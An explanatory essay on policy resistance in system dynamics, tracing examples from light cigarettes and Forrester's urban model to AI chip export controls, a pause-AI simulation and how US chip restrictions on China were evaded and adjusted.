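# Policy resistance: how feedback can defeat AI regulation, export controls and safety measures

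## What policy resistance is and how Forrester and Sterman explained it

Policy resistance is the tendency of an intervention "to be defeated by the response of the system to the intervention itself", as John Sterman (2001) puts it in *System Dynamics Modeling*. Sterman is a professor of management at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). His field, system dynamics, uses computer simulation to study companies, cities and economies as webs of causes that feed back on one another. Jay Forrester, an engineer, founded the field at MIT in the 1950s. People affected by a policy have goals of their own, and when the policy pushes them away from those goals they adjust, sometimes by enough to undo it. Sterman's examples come from public health, traffic, fisheries and business. But a government that restricts sales of AI chips, or a regulator that orders safety tests, also acts on people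 who can adjust, and the worth of the measure depends on how much of its effect remains after they do.

Low-tar cigarettes are one of the examples on Sterman's list. Manufacturers put tiny ventilation holes around the filter, which let in air that dilutes the smoke, so a smoking machine records less tar and nicotine. But smokers want the nicotine, so when they get less of it per puff, they take longer and more frequent drags, hold the smoke in their lungs and smoke more cigarettes a day. Many also block the holes with their fingers, according to *Misperceptions of "light" cigarettes abound*. The machine does none of this. *The Effects of Filter Ventilation and Expanded Tobacco* describes the standard test as a poor imitation of how people smoke, yet Australian packets carried its tar readings until 2006. The indicator (the machine's readings) improved far more than the target variable (the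 amount of toxic smoke that reaches the lungs).

It is less clear how much of the benefit smokers cancel. The filter's direct effect is what it would achieve if nobody changed their habits, and the extra smoking is a compensating response. Resistance is partial when the response cancels some of the direct effect, complete when it cancels all of it, and perverse when it makes the problem worse than before. Rival answers for smokers cover all three cases. A Japanese study, *Smoking cigarettes of low nicotine yield does not reduce nicotine intake*, suggests that resistance is partial. It compared men whose cigarettes yielded 0.1 mg of nicotine with men whose brands averaged 1.1 mg. Based on those yields, the first group should have taken in one-eleventh as much nicotine, but their urine contained a little over half as much cotinine, a breakdown product of nicotine (535 against 1,010 nanograms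 per milligram of creatinine). About half of the promised reduction therefore survived, though the two groups were different men who had chosen their own brands, and those who chose weak cigarettes may have craved nicotine less to begin with.

*Misperceptions* argues that smokers cancel the benefit completely, and cites toxicological and epidemiological evidence of no significant gain in health. Sterman goes further and lists a rise in the intake of carcinogens and carbon monoxide. That could happen, since a smoker who restores the nicotine also takes in whatever comes with it. But he gives the claim only one entry in a table, and the health evidence fits a cancelled benefit better than a net harm.

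Compensation is not inevitable either. It depends on whether smoking harder can supply the nicotine that smokers want. Light cigarettes keep the normal amount of nicotine in the tobacco, so smokers can still get it out. *A review of the evidence on cigarettes with reduced addictiveness potential* (Donny and White, 2022) covers trials of cigarettes with very little nicotine in the tobacco, down to 0.4 mg per gram. After six weeks in one trial, people on the weakest cigarettes smoked 25 to 40% fewer a day than people on ordinary ones. Participants in such trials can cheat by smoking other cigarettes, but on a hospital ward where they could get no others, smoking fell by about five cigarettes a day and carbon monoxide levels also fell. A smaller cut in nicotine, to 5.2 mg per gram, may still lead smokers to compensate.

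The smoker who tops up on nicotine is part of a feedback loop, a closed chain of causes in which a change comes back to affect the thing that first changed. This one is a balancing loop, which opposes change, as a thermostat does when someone opens a window in winter. A reinforcing loop amplifies change, as when one shop lowers its price to win customers, its rival follows, and the first has to go lower still. Sterman adds stocks, flows, delays and nonlinear relationships. A stock is an accumulated quantity, such as the water in a bathtub, and flows fill or drain it. A national debt is also a stock, and it keeps growing while the yearly deficit shrinks. A delay is the time between an action and its effect, or between an effect and the response to it. Sterman (2002), in *System Dynamics*, mentions the drinker who decides to have another before the last one has taken effect. Many relationships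 are nonlinear, meaning the effect is out of proportion to the cause. For example, pressure from a boss raises effort until the goal looks impossible, and then people give up.

### From radar antennas to cities

Forrester came to these ideas through his work on machines. During the Second World War he built a servomechanism, a control device that measures its own error and corrects it, to keep a ship's radar antenna steady as the ship rolled. He joined MIT's new management school in 1956 and soon talked with people from General Electric. In *The beginning of system dynamics*, he recalled that they were puzzled because their household appliance plants sometimes worked three or four shifts, then had to lay off half their staff a few years later. The managers blamed the business cycle. Forrester asked how they decided on hiring and inventory, then simulated the consequences week by week, by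 hand in a notebook. According to Lane and Sterman's *Jay Wright Forrester* (2011), he found that employment and production swung up and down even when customer demand was constant. Each manager was reacting sensibly to local information, but their combined decisions caused the swings they were trying to smooth out.

In 1968 John Collins, a former mayor of Boston, took the office next to Forrester's and brought in people from politics and business for weekly discussions about cities. These discussions led to Forrester's book *Urban Dynamics* (1969), which models an imaginary city where housing, businesses and population share a fixed area of land. He used the model to test four common remedies for a depressed inner city: jobs programmes, training, federal money and low-cost housing. Forrester (1971) reported in *Counterintuitive Behavior of Social Systems* that all four ranged from ineffective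 to harmful, for the city's poor as well as for its economy.

Low-cost housing did the most damage. Forrester argued that as buildings age, jobs decline and population rises, because older factories offer fewer jobs and older houses pass to poorer families who live in them more densely. New low-cost housing attracts people on low incomes from other areas, but jobs do not follow them. The housing takes up land that employers could have used and makes the area less attractive to anyone who might create work. People stop moving in only when unemployment and crowding have made the area no better a prospect than anywhere else. By then, local incomes cannot maintain all the buildings, so some are abandoned while families crowd into others.

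The migration described so far acts as a balancing loop that cancels the improvement. There is also a reinforcing loop, because visible destitution raises the pressure for more cheap housing. Forrester proposed the reverse of the policy of the time. He wanted to reduce the amount of ageing housing and give the land to employers, and he thought this could be done without driving out the people already there.

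Forrester also argued in the 1971 paper that social systems barely react to most of the changes people try. They have a few sensitive points, he wrote, but intuition usually leads people to push these in the wrong direction, and a policy that brings improvement for five or ten years tends to do harm after that. He came close to Sterman's later definition when discussing birth control in a model of world population. Fewer births relieve crowding and hunger, which lets population climb again, so the programme's first success "can set in motion forces to defeat the program".

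### The dispute over *Urban Dynamics*

Critics have challenged most of the model's assumptions. Babcock (1972), in *Assumptions In Forrester's Urban Dynamics Model And Their Implications*, examined it for built-in bias. Ulak (2023), in *Diagrammatic Abstractions*, objects that Forrester cited no other literature to support his assumptions, judged a city by its economic health, and left out the suburbs, where many businesses and better-off residents had moved. The US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) paid about $210,000 for a study of the model's usefulness. Alfeld, who directed the work at MIT, says in *Urban dynamics* that HUD's advisers would accept no relationship without published support and so "essentially rejected everything".

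Alfeld argues that the model helped in practice. In Lowell, Massachusetts, where unemployment was stuck at 12%, the school board turned down a bargain on an empty factory to keep it for industry. Six months later a company bought it and moved 1,000 jobs into the city. He concedes that nobody could separate the model's influence from everything else happening in Lowell, so the evidence is anecdotal.

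A more informative kind of criticism changes the assumptions and runs the model again. Jarzynka (2006), a declared supporter of subsidised housing, did this in her master's essay, *Low Income Housing in the Context of Jay Forrester’s Urban Dynamics*. Forrester's model keeps all low-income housing in a single stock, so derelict flats count as available homes. The city therefore appears to have more low-income homes than low-income households, and newcomers arrive for housing that nobody could live in. Under that assumption, it would be unsurprising if building more homes did no good. When Jarzynka moved the unlivable units into a separate stock, a housing shortage for the poor appeared, fewer poor people came, and their unemployment eased. Nothing else changed, and she concluded that the result gave no grounds for rejecting the model. That run contained no housing programme, so by itself it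 tests Forrester's account of urban decline more than his verdict on new homes. She does add, with some amazement, that the model's predictions often match published evaluations of real housing policies.

Forrester had heard a version of the objection before. When he told a class of city officials that poor districts had too much low-cost housing, a man from Harlem replied that there was certainly not too much in Harlem. Forrester meant more than the local economy could support, and the same official later brought him a report on how much housing stood empty in every borough of New York. Having more housing than the economy can support is a fair explanation of why buildings fall derelict, but it does not justify treating derelict buildings as homes that draw people in.

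Jarzynka also questioned a multiplier that makes poor people up to three times as likely to move to the city because it has a housing programme. She argues that waiting lists are long and that no city gains an advantage if federal money goes to every city. Yet when she removed the multiplier, the outcome barely changed at any of three building rates. Forrester's conclusion therefore does not depend on the multiplier, though it still relies on people moving readily to wherever conditions improve. He accepted that, as a result, urban programmes can succeed only if they eventually raise the average quality of life nationwide.

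Detroit is a harder case for Forrester. The city built little public housing, cleared large tracts for business and had a skilled workforce, yet employers stayed away and some 60,000 lots lay empty. Jarzynka reproduced this in the model by strengthening better-off people's reluctance to live among the poor, her rough stand-in for racism. She took the small size of the change as support for the model. But the result also means that clearing land, which was central to Forrester's remedy, may bring no jobs. Migration could plausibly offset a local improvement, but the stronger claim, that cheap housing leaves the poor worse off, rests on model values for which Forrester gave no sources.

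### Why planners miss the response

Forrester had blamed the human mind, which evolution never prepared for systems of this kind. Sterman, in his textbook *Business Dynamics* (2000) and in the 2001 article, explained what people get wrong. They see experience as a chain of events in which a problem appears, someone makes a decision, and a result follows. Suppose that a firm's profits fall and its managers cut staff and rush out new products. The layoffs ruin morale and overload the remaining staff. Products reach customers with faults, complaints pile up, and the best engineers leave for competitors. The managers see a new crisis that seems to come from outside, because they did not consider side effects, delays or other people's goals. In *All models are wrong*, Sterman (2002) wrote that "There are no side effects—only effects," meaning that people use the term "side effects" for effects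 they failed to anticipate.

Sterman has experiments to back this up. In the Beer Distribution Game, players run a supply chain with one product, and each has a single customer and a single supplier. The rules take 15 minutes to learn, yet players produce wild swings in output and inventory, much like General Electric's, and their costs average ten times the optimum. In an even simpler task, students see a graph of the water flowing into and out of a bathtub and have to sketch the amount in the tub. Graduate students at an elite business school scored 46% on average, and only 36% of a group at MIT got the answer right, even with generous marking. Many drew a water level that copied the shape of the inflow. To check whether people simply could not read graphs, Sterman gave 172 people at MIT's management school a chart of shoppers entering and leaving a department store. Of these, 94% could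 say when the most people entered and left, but only 42% could say when the store was fullest.

These results make it plausible that intelligent planners overlook accumulation and delay. They provide little evidence of how often real policies fail for that reason, and the bathtub task involves no feedback. Sterman's list of examples can't show how often this happens either, since he compiled it from failures. Some entries don't clearly illustrate policy resistance. One is that Americans spend heavily on health care and die younger than people in other rich countries, which is a bad outcome, but the entry includes no response that defeated a policy. The economist Albert Hirschman had already complained in 1991 that opponents of reform use such stories too readily.

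Donella Meadows, one of Sterman's first teachers in the field, used the term more narrowly. *Thinking in Systems* (2008) describes policy resistance as a trap in which several actors pull one stock toward different goals. Her example is the supply of illegal drugs. Addicts want the supply high, the police want it low, and dealers want a price that keeps them in business. When the police seize more at the border, the street price rises and smuggling becomes more profitable. Everyone works hard, and their combined efforts hold the supply at a level that nobody likes. Alfeld saw something similar in suburban towns. Parents win money for better schools, and the schools attract more families. Taxes rise to pay for roads and services, and voters then hold down teachers' pay rises.

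Sterman explains policy resistance largely by ignorance, but in Meadows's explanation it can occur without any. Police may know exactly how smugglers will react, but the smugglers will still react. A planner who has overlooked a response can redesign the policy around it, as the makers of very-low-nicotine cigarettes did. When goals conflict, a better forecast changes little, and Meadows advised looking for a goal that the parties could share.

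## How to trace the responses to an AI intervention and estimate what survives

To build a model, Sterman first draws the feedback loops, then adds the stocks and flows, writes equations, estimates their parameters and runs the simulation. Anyone judging an AI rule can do much the same on paper. Suppose a government bans the sale of advanced AI chips to a rival country, which removes 100 units of computing power that the rival would otherwise have had. All the figures for this fictional ban are illustrative and don't describe any real controls, including US controls on chips for China.

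### From the target variable to the loops

The first step is to name the target variable, which here is all the computing power that the rival's developers can use, wherever the machines are. Chip exports are easier to count, but they are only an indicator, because they could fall to zero while the developers rent the same chips in a data centre abroad. If the government is really worried about what the rival's AI systems can do, computing power is also only an indicator, and better software becomes one of the responses to watch for.

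The direct effect is the 100 units, measured against what the rival would have had without the ban, not against last year's level. A ban can work even if the rival's computing power keeps growing, provided it would have grown by 100 units more without the ban.

The next step is to list everyone who loses from the ban and what each can do about it. The rival's developers can buy smuggled chips, rent computing power in a third country or write software that needs less of it. Their government can pay for chip factories at home. The exporters lose sales, so they may lobby for exemptions or design a chip that falls just under the legal limit. In *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, Paz (2025) gives a checklist of such moves by regulated firms, which may reduce their formal exposure to a rule without reducing the harm, shift work to another organisation or country, pass the risk on to downstream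 users, or switch to a similar practice that is harder to see. Paz regards these moves as normal behaviour under constraint, which seems right, but a checklist can't be used to predict how large each response will be. It also helps to list the winners, such as the rival's own chipmakers, who gain because the ban removes their strongest competitors.

Each move then becomes a loop that starts and ends at the shortfall, the amount of computing power still missing. A shortfall raises chip prices in the rival country, higher prices attract smugglers, and the smuggled chips reduce the shortfall. That loop might take months. A shortfall also leads the government to subsidise factories, whose chips reduce it too, but perhaps only after five years. The drawing should show these delays because the quick responses will dominate any early review of the ban. It should leave out any factory that the rival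 had already decided to build before the ban, because that factory is part of the counterfactual and counting it as a reaction makes the ban look weaker than it is.

### How strong the response is

The simplest measure of strength is a single number, g. Suppose each unit of remaining shortfall calls forth g units of replacement. If the shortfall is S, the replacement is gS, so S = 100 − gS, and therefore

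S = 100/(1 + g)

The shortfall is 50 units when g is 1, 25 when g is 3 and 10 when g is 9. A response of this kind weakens the ban but cannot cancel or reverse it, because the replacement continues only while there is a shortfall. For the Japanese smokers of weak cigarettes, whose nicotine intake fell by about half as much as promised, g would be a little under 1.

When several responses run at once, their strengths add up. Say smuggling has a strength of 0.5 and renting abroad 1.5. The total is 2, so the shortfall is 33, with smugglers supplying 17 units and foreign data centres 50. If the government then stops all the smuggling, it might expect the shortfall to rise by 17 units. The shortfall rises only to 40, because developers now rent 60 units abroad. An enforcement agency that reported all the smuggling it stopped as its gain would overstate that gain two and a half times.

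Finding g for a real rule is much harder. Sterman accepts statistics, the history of similar cases and expert opinion as sources for such numbers. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) tries to measure one response to a legal cap on computing power. It takes a catalogue of past algorithmic innovations, which are improvements in how developers design and train models, and counts how many needed less computing power than a given cap would allow. So many did that the paper predicts caps alone would do little to slow algorithmic progress, and even doubling a cap changes the count only slightly. The count shows that developers could respond to a cap in this way, but it does not give g, because developers under a cap might not have found the same innovations as quickly and the count leaves out how much computing power each one saves.

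Even if nobody can estimate g, we can still ask how large it would have to be for the rule to fail. Suppose the government needs the rival to be at least 40 units short. The ban then works as long as g is no more than 1.5, and experts can debate whether that is likely. Gan (2026) applies the same method to a bigger unknown in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. In Gan's model, a regulator promises to cap the monthly risk of an AI catastrophe and to delay development by no more than 12 months. Whether it can keep both promises depends on how much protection a month of safety research provides, which nobody has measured. Gan calculates that the protection would have to be at least 57% of a value fitted to a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The scenario rests on judgement, and reaching 57% does not guarantee success, but the regulator at least learns which quantity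 to investigate.

### When the replacement builds up

Rented computing power disappears when the developers stop paying for it, but a chip factory stays. Replacement of that kind is a stock, so what matters is how fast it fills. Suppose the rival adds capacity each year equal to 20% of the remaining shortfall. Then S' = −0.2S (S' is the rate at which S changes), and

S = 100e^(−0.2t)

where t is the number of years since the ban began. The shortfall is 67 after two years, 37 after five and 14 after ten. A claim that "half the effect survives" would be meaningless here without a date.

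The ban still delays the rival. The rival's total shortfall over all years is 100/0.2 = 500 unit-years, the same as if it had lost the full 100 units for five years and then regained them all. About 316 of those unit-years fall within the first five years, so the government should have a use for the delay early on.

If the government lifts the ban after five years, the rival can import chips again and also keeps the 63 units it has built. It then has more computing power than it would have had without the ban, and after another five years this surplus has made up for everything the ban withheld. Making up the loss would take five years however long the ban lasted, because a longer ban withholds more but also leaves more new capacity behind. This assumes that the new capacity lasts, but in practice chips wear out and factories may close once better foreign chips are on sale again.

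At least one well-studied historical response outlasted its cause. Juhász (2018), in *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption*, compared regions of the French Empire where the Napoleonic Wars and blockade cut trade with Britain by different amounts. The regions that lost more of this trade expanded mechanised cotton spinning further. They were still doing more of it long after the wars, and industry there produced more per head until the second half of the nineteenth century. But Pseudoerasmus (2016), in *The Napoleonic blockade & the infant industry argument*, points out that France went on protecting its cotton industry for decades, which may have kept it backward compared with Britain's. Because the spinning mills survived in a sheltered market, they are weaker evidence about the 63 units, which would have to compete with imports.

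The rival can also end up with too much capacity while the ban is still in force. Suppose its builders again order 20% of the shortfall each year, but the orders take five years to arrive on average. (The delay is first-order, meaning that deliveries run at a fifth of the outstanding orders per year, so some arrive early and others very late.) Call the outstanding orders P. Then P' = 0.2S − 0.2P and S' = −0.2P, which combine into

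S'' + 0.2S' + 0.04S = 0

A weight bouncing on a spring obeys an equation of the same form. The course notes *Second-order performance* give a formula for how far such a system overshoots. The overshoot depends only on the damping ratio, which measures how quickly the bouncing dies away. Here the ratio is 0.5, so the overshoot is about 16%. New capacity passes 100 units after 12 years and peaks at 116 after 18.

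| Years since the ban | Shortfall if g = 1 | Shortfall if capacity builds up at 20% a year | The same with a five-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 50 | 67 | 93 |
| 5 | 50 | 37 | 66 |
| 10 | 50 | 14 | 15 |
| 18 | 50 | 3 | −16 (a surplus) |

The delay helps the ban at first. After five years the rival is still 66 units short, and an official reviewing the ban might call it a success. But by then the builders have another 53 units on order, and they keep placing new orders to fill a shortfall that those deliveries will largely cover. They would not overshoot if they subtracted existing orders before placing new ones, or if, at this rate of ordering, the average delay were 15 months or less. Sterman says that people commonly ignore delays even when they have been told about them. Chip companies presumably watch their order books more closely than that, so the 16% is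 better taken as a warning than as a forecast.

Some stocks keep growing during an intervention even though nobody means to resist it. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models two countries whose AI systems are six months apart. The follower does its own research and also learns from the leader, and this learning closes about 11% of the gap in capability each month. The learning fades as the gap narrows, so if the leader stops, the follower needs 12 months to catch up instead of six. If both countries agree to pause, the gap stays the same, but each country's computing power keeps doubling every six months. After two years, a follower that secretly resumed work would catch up in 5.74 months, leaving the leader less time to notice and respond. An inspector who tracked only the gap would see no change. Gan calls the inputs illustrative, and the continued doubling is doubtful because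 investors might buy fewer chips if nobody could use them to train stronger models.

### A model of pausing AI

A much larger model came out of AI Safety Camp, an online programme that ran from January to April 2026. One of its teams set out to map the routes to an international treaty that would pause AI development. The team did not assume that a treaty was the best intervention, though it hoped to give strategic advice to the campaign group PauseAI and its allies. In *Systems Dynamics Model for Pausing AI*, WillPetillo, lwen2027 and colleagues describe how they wrote plain-language stories of cause and effect, looked for research that supported or contradicted them, drew the stories as maps and turned the maps into a simulation.

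The model has three layers. "Reality" contains the technology and the market, "Perception" contains present and expected harms, and "Response" contains the politics, in which industry influence, activism and public concern shape regulation. The "Reality" layer has reinforcing loops, in which more capable AI attracts investment and provides better tools for building the next generation. Safety research also benefits from these tools, but it competes with capability work for resources. In the main balancing loop, which runs through all three layers, AI does harm, the public grows angry, and governments restrict the technology. Activists speed this loop up, while companies slow it down. In another reinforcing loop, a growing industry has more money to lobby against regulation, and successful lobbying lets it grow further.

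The paper concludes that the route from harm to regulation has many steps, each of which takes time and weakens the pressure to regulate. A modest transparency law could therefore matter more than it appears to if it lets governments react faster to the next incident.

Their clearest result comes from a miniature model with only a capacity, such as AI capability, and a limiter, such as regulation. The simplest equations that fit their description are

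C' = a(C − L) and L' = b(C − L)

where C is the capacity, L is the limiter, and C starts out larger than L. The gap between them drives both. It makes capability grow at rate a, and it makes governments add restrictions at rate b. Subtracting one equation from the other shows that the gap itself changes at the rate (a − b) times its size. If b/a is below 1, the gap grows exponentially and so does capability. If b/a is exactly 1, the gap stays constant and capability grows in a straight line. Above 1 the gap shrinks towards zero and capability levels off. This matches what the authors report, including their remark that the other inputs change only the timing and the final level.

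However, the final level can matter a great deal. In these equations, capability rises by the initial gap divided by (b/a − 1) before it stops. The full model measures capability on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means artificial general intelligence. Suppose capability starts at 0.5 and the limiter at 0.3. To stop capability at 1, regulation has to respond 1.4 times as fast as capability grows. At 1.1 times as fast, capability would in principle level off at 2.5, far above the range where the model is meaningful.

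The miniature model also omits the delays that the authors stress elsewhere. If governments respond to the gap with a first-order delay, capability settles only if b/a is above 1 and the average delay is shorter than 1/a. At a growth rate of 0.5 a year, the average delay must be less than two years. The authors did not do a sensitivity analysis, which would vary the inputs systematically to see which results hold up. They cite limited time and tools and leave it for later.

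### False precision and the case for small models

Critics of system dynamics have long objected that putting exact numbers on poorly understood things makes guesses look like knowledge. Public anger about AI, for example, has no natural unit, but a graph of it rising from 0.3 to 0.6 may look like a measurement. WillPetillo and colleagues reply that building the model instead made them aware of more gaps in their knowledge, because they grew uncomfortable with unexamined assumptions once they had to write them down precisely enough to calculate with. They regard the diagram as the main product and the simulation as a check on its consistency.

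That is a good reason to build a model, but people who only see the graph benefit less. The paper also describes reconsidering the logic behind the model when it produces an implausible outcome. This is a sensible way to catch mistakes, but Forrester argued that intuition about such systems is often wrong. A team that keeps revising its model until the results look reasonable could remove surprising results it could have learned from.

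Ghaffarzadegan, Lyneis and Richardson, in *How Small System Dynamics Models Can Help the Public Policy Process*, recommend models with a few stocks and at most seven or eight major loops. Readers can understand the whole structure of such a model, and its builders can test every number in it. They illustrate this with a version of Forrester's city model that has three stocks (housing, business buildings and people). When they added a jobs programme but switched off the loops that link employment to migration and to business construction, unemployment fell. When they switched the loops back on, newcomers arrived for the jobs, businesses built slightly less, and the gain disappeared. They also found that the city did not decay if housing lasted no longer than business premises and was no easier to build, although unemployment still rose. They think this would be almost impossible to discover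 from Forrester's full model.

Their other example is a model of welfare in New York State. Raising the capacity of services for families on welfare by 20% increased the number of families at risk. More people moved into low-paid jobs, which overloaded the services meant to keep them there, and many returned to welfare. When the modellers held the chance of returning constant, the extra capacity reduced the welfare rolls, as officials would expect. The perverse result therefore depends on the one curve that sets the chance of returning, which the modellers based on meetings with experts, and that dependence would be easy to miss in a large model.

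A small model may leave out a loop that matters. Ghaffarzadegan and colleagues admit this and say modellers may first have to build a large model to find out which loops dominate. The 100-unit example, for instance, leaves out the exporters' lobbying, which could end the ban before the rival's factories have delivered anything.

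## How to judge whether an intervention was defeated: US chip controls on China

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) barred sales to China of AI chips as capable as Nvidia's 2020 A100, and of machines for making such chips. Four years later some people cite these controls as a success and others as a classic case of a policy backfiring. Nvidia has lost most of the Chinese market to Huawei and other local firms. Yet China's biggest technology companies complain that they can't get enough computing power, which is what Washington wanted. Whether the controls were defeated depends on which variable they are supposed to change and on what China would have done without them.

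### How Nvidia and China got around the controls

The 2022 rule covered only chips that were both fast at calculating and fast at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia responded first, slowing down the data exchange and selling the resulting chips in China as the A800 and H800. BIS closed this loophole in November 2023, and Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* mentions press reports that further updates would follow at least once a year. Nvidia then designed the H20 to fit under the new limits. The H20 is a cut-down H200 with less than a sixth of the processing power, according to McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank.

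Smugglers brought better chips into China. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, finds evidence in indictments and investigative reporting that they had moved nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of a single Nvidia H100. Because much smuggling goes undetected, the paper's median estimate is higher, at 660,000, or about a third of China's total computing power, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

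Documented shipments are a poor guide to the scale of chip smuggling. In *Covert Compute*, written for C4ADS, a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, Kondi (2026) searched trade data and found 50 shipments diverted through Vietnam, India and Malaysia, worth a total of $13.4 million. But according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggling on that one route.

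Chinese companies could also rent the chips legally, as long as neither the owner nor its parent company was headquartered in China. In *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, Grunewald (2026) describes Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that bought at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia servers and rented them to Alibaba and others. US officials suspect that some of its chips ended up in China, which Megaspeed denies. Grunewald thinks that smuggled and rented chips together make up almost half of China's AI computing power.

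Meanwhile Huawei expanded production of its Ascend AI chips, which the Chinese manufacturer SMIC makes for it. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, by SemiAnalysis, puts SMIC's advanced capacity at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, rising to 80,000 in 2027. SemiAnalysis expects this to support a large share of Chinese demand for dies (the silicon pieces that do the calculating). McGuire thinks Huawei is falling further behind. They disagree partly because the SemiAnalysis forecast is about dies, and a finished AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, which the US has controlled since December 2024. McGuire cites another SemiAnalysis estimate, that Huawei could make 1.5 million dies in 2025 but complete only 200,000 to 300,000 chips. He adds that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made nearly three million dies for Huawei in 2023 and 2024 in breach of the controls. Some of Huawei's apparent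 success at home may therefore be another form of evasion.

Software also helped. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, trained its V3 model in 2024 on about 2,000 H800s, a small number for a model of that quality. Chinese developers also publish the weights of many models, so anyone can run and adapt them. In *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, Tao (2026) reports that open-source software now supports DeepSeek's V4-Pro on several Huawei systems. This makes Huawei's chips more useful, which should attract more programmers to them. But American developers can copy published methods and run them on far more chips, so efficiency improves China's capabilities more than it narrows the gap with the US. McGuire notes that DeepSeek has repeatedly called computing power its biggest constraint.

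Beijing's restrictions on materials put pressure on Washington but do not add to China's computing power. In 2023 China began to require export licences for gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips. It banned their sale to the US in December 2024, a day after Washington announced another round of chip controls. In October 2025 it announced much broader controls on rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and many electronic parts. The two governments then agreed a truce in which Beijing suspended the new rare-earth controls for a year and Washington suspended a rule that extended its export blacklist to companies majority-owned by blacklisted ones. An analyst who models every response as a source of chips could easily miss this kind of retaliation.

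### Washington opens one route and closes another

Lobbying by exporters, which the 100-unit example left out, also affected the controls. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied for months to sell the H200 in China, and President Trump agreed in December 2025, after a summit with Xi Jinping. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published on 15 January, replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review. The change could have undone much of the export-control policy. McGuire calculated that importing three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself in any year before 2028 or 2029.

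Beijing kept out most of the H200 chips that the US had approved for export to China. *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that a US official, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress in July that very few had arrived. By November about 600,000 were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large-scale imports, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 had entered mainland China. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October, then stopped shipping them without saying why.

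McGuire had argued that Beijing's earlier refusal of the H20 was almost certainly a negotiating tactic to get better chips. China then got permission to buy a better chip, the H200, but Beijing refused most of those too. It may still be holding out for Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, but a wish to protect Huawei now looks like the simpler explanation. China's technology companies wanted the H200s, so it is misleading to treat China as a single actor here. Beijing's refusal therefore caused part of the country's chip shortage in 2026. That part can be attributed to American controls only if Beijing would have let the chips in had Washington never restricted them.

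Washington was much slower to deal with rental. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on 31 May, reminded exporters that companies headquartered in China need a licence wherever they are located, a requirement that dates from November 2023. The requirement applied to companies that acquired chips, so those that rented them could continue. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a US agency was mapping these rentals by August, after the Chinese model Kimi K3 drew attention to them.

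BIS (2026) said the new rule was meant to stop companies from getting around the controls "through remote computing arrangements involving data centers in third countries". According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), BIS filed the rule on 16 November and it took effect three days later. Exporters now need a licence for chips that they know will go into a data centre providing significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. "Significant" means more than 12 million points of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. About 760 H200s would reach that limit.

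BIS also tried to anticipate how companies would respond next. An operator might split a large Chinese customer's computing among several small sites, so the rule adds together data centres that work as a linked whole. Most companies now need licences to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, because the chips might be diverted. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence. Morrison Foerster, a law firm, is already advising operators with several sites to consider separating the computing power that serves Chinese customers from the rest. The advice is sensible, but such separation might open a new gap in the controls.

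### Market share or computing power

Arguments that the controls backfired usually begin with Nvidia's market share in China. Huang says it was about 95% before the controls, as quoted in ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026), and Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* gives 90%. Estimates for 2025 differ more, with the research firms Bernstein and Hutong 15 percentage points apart. *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) reports the higher figure.

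| Period | Nvidia's share | What it is a share of | Who gives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the controls | about 95% | Nvidia's market in China | Huang, in ABC News |
| Before the controls | 90% | AI computing power in China | Epoch AI |
| 2025 | 55% | China's AI chip market | Hutong, in Kok and colleagues |
| 2025 | about 40%, roughly equal to Huawei | China's AI chip market | Bernstein, in ABC News |
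| 2026 (forecast) | about 8%, against about 50% for Huawei | China's AI chip market | Bernstein, in ABC News |

A market share can be a share of revenue, of chips or of computing power, and these differ when one supplier's chips are faster and more expensive. A share of legal sales in China would also leave out the Nvidia chips that Chinese companies smuggle in or rent abroad. Still, all the figures suggest that Nvidia's share has fallen, and nobody disputes that it has lost a great deal of business.

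China's chip industry can grow under export controls even as the country's total computing power falls. Suppose a country imports 100 units of chips a year and makes 5. After a ban, imports fall to 10 and domestic output rises to 30. The domestic share of supply has risen from about 5% to 75%, and the local industry is six times its former size, but total supply has fallen from 105 to 40. The ban has failed badly if its aim was to protect the exporter's sales or keep the country dependent on foreign chips. If the aim was to limit computing power, it is mostly working, because local factories have replaced only 25 of the 90 lost units.

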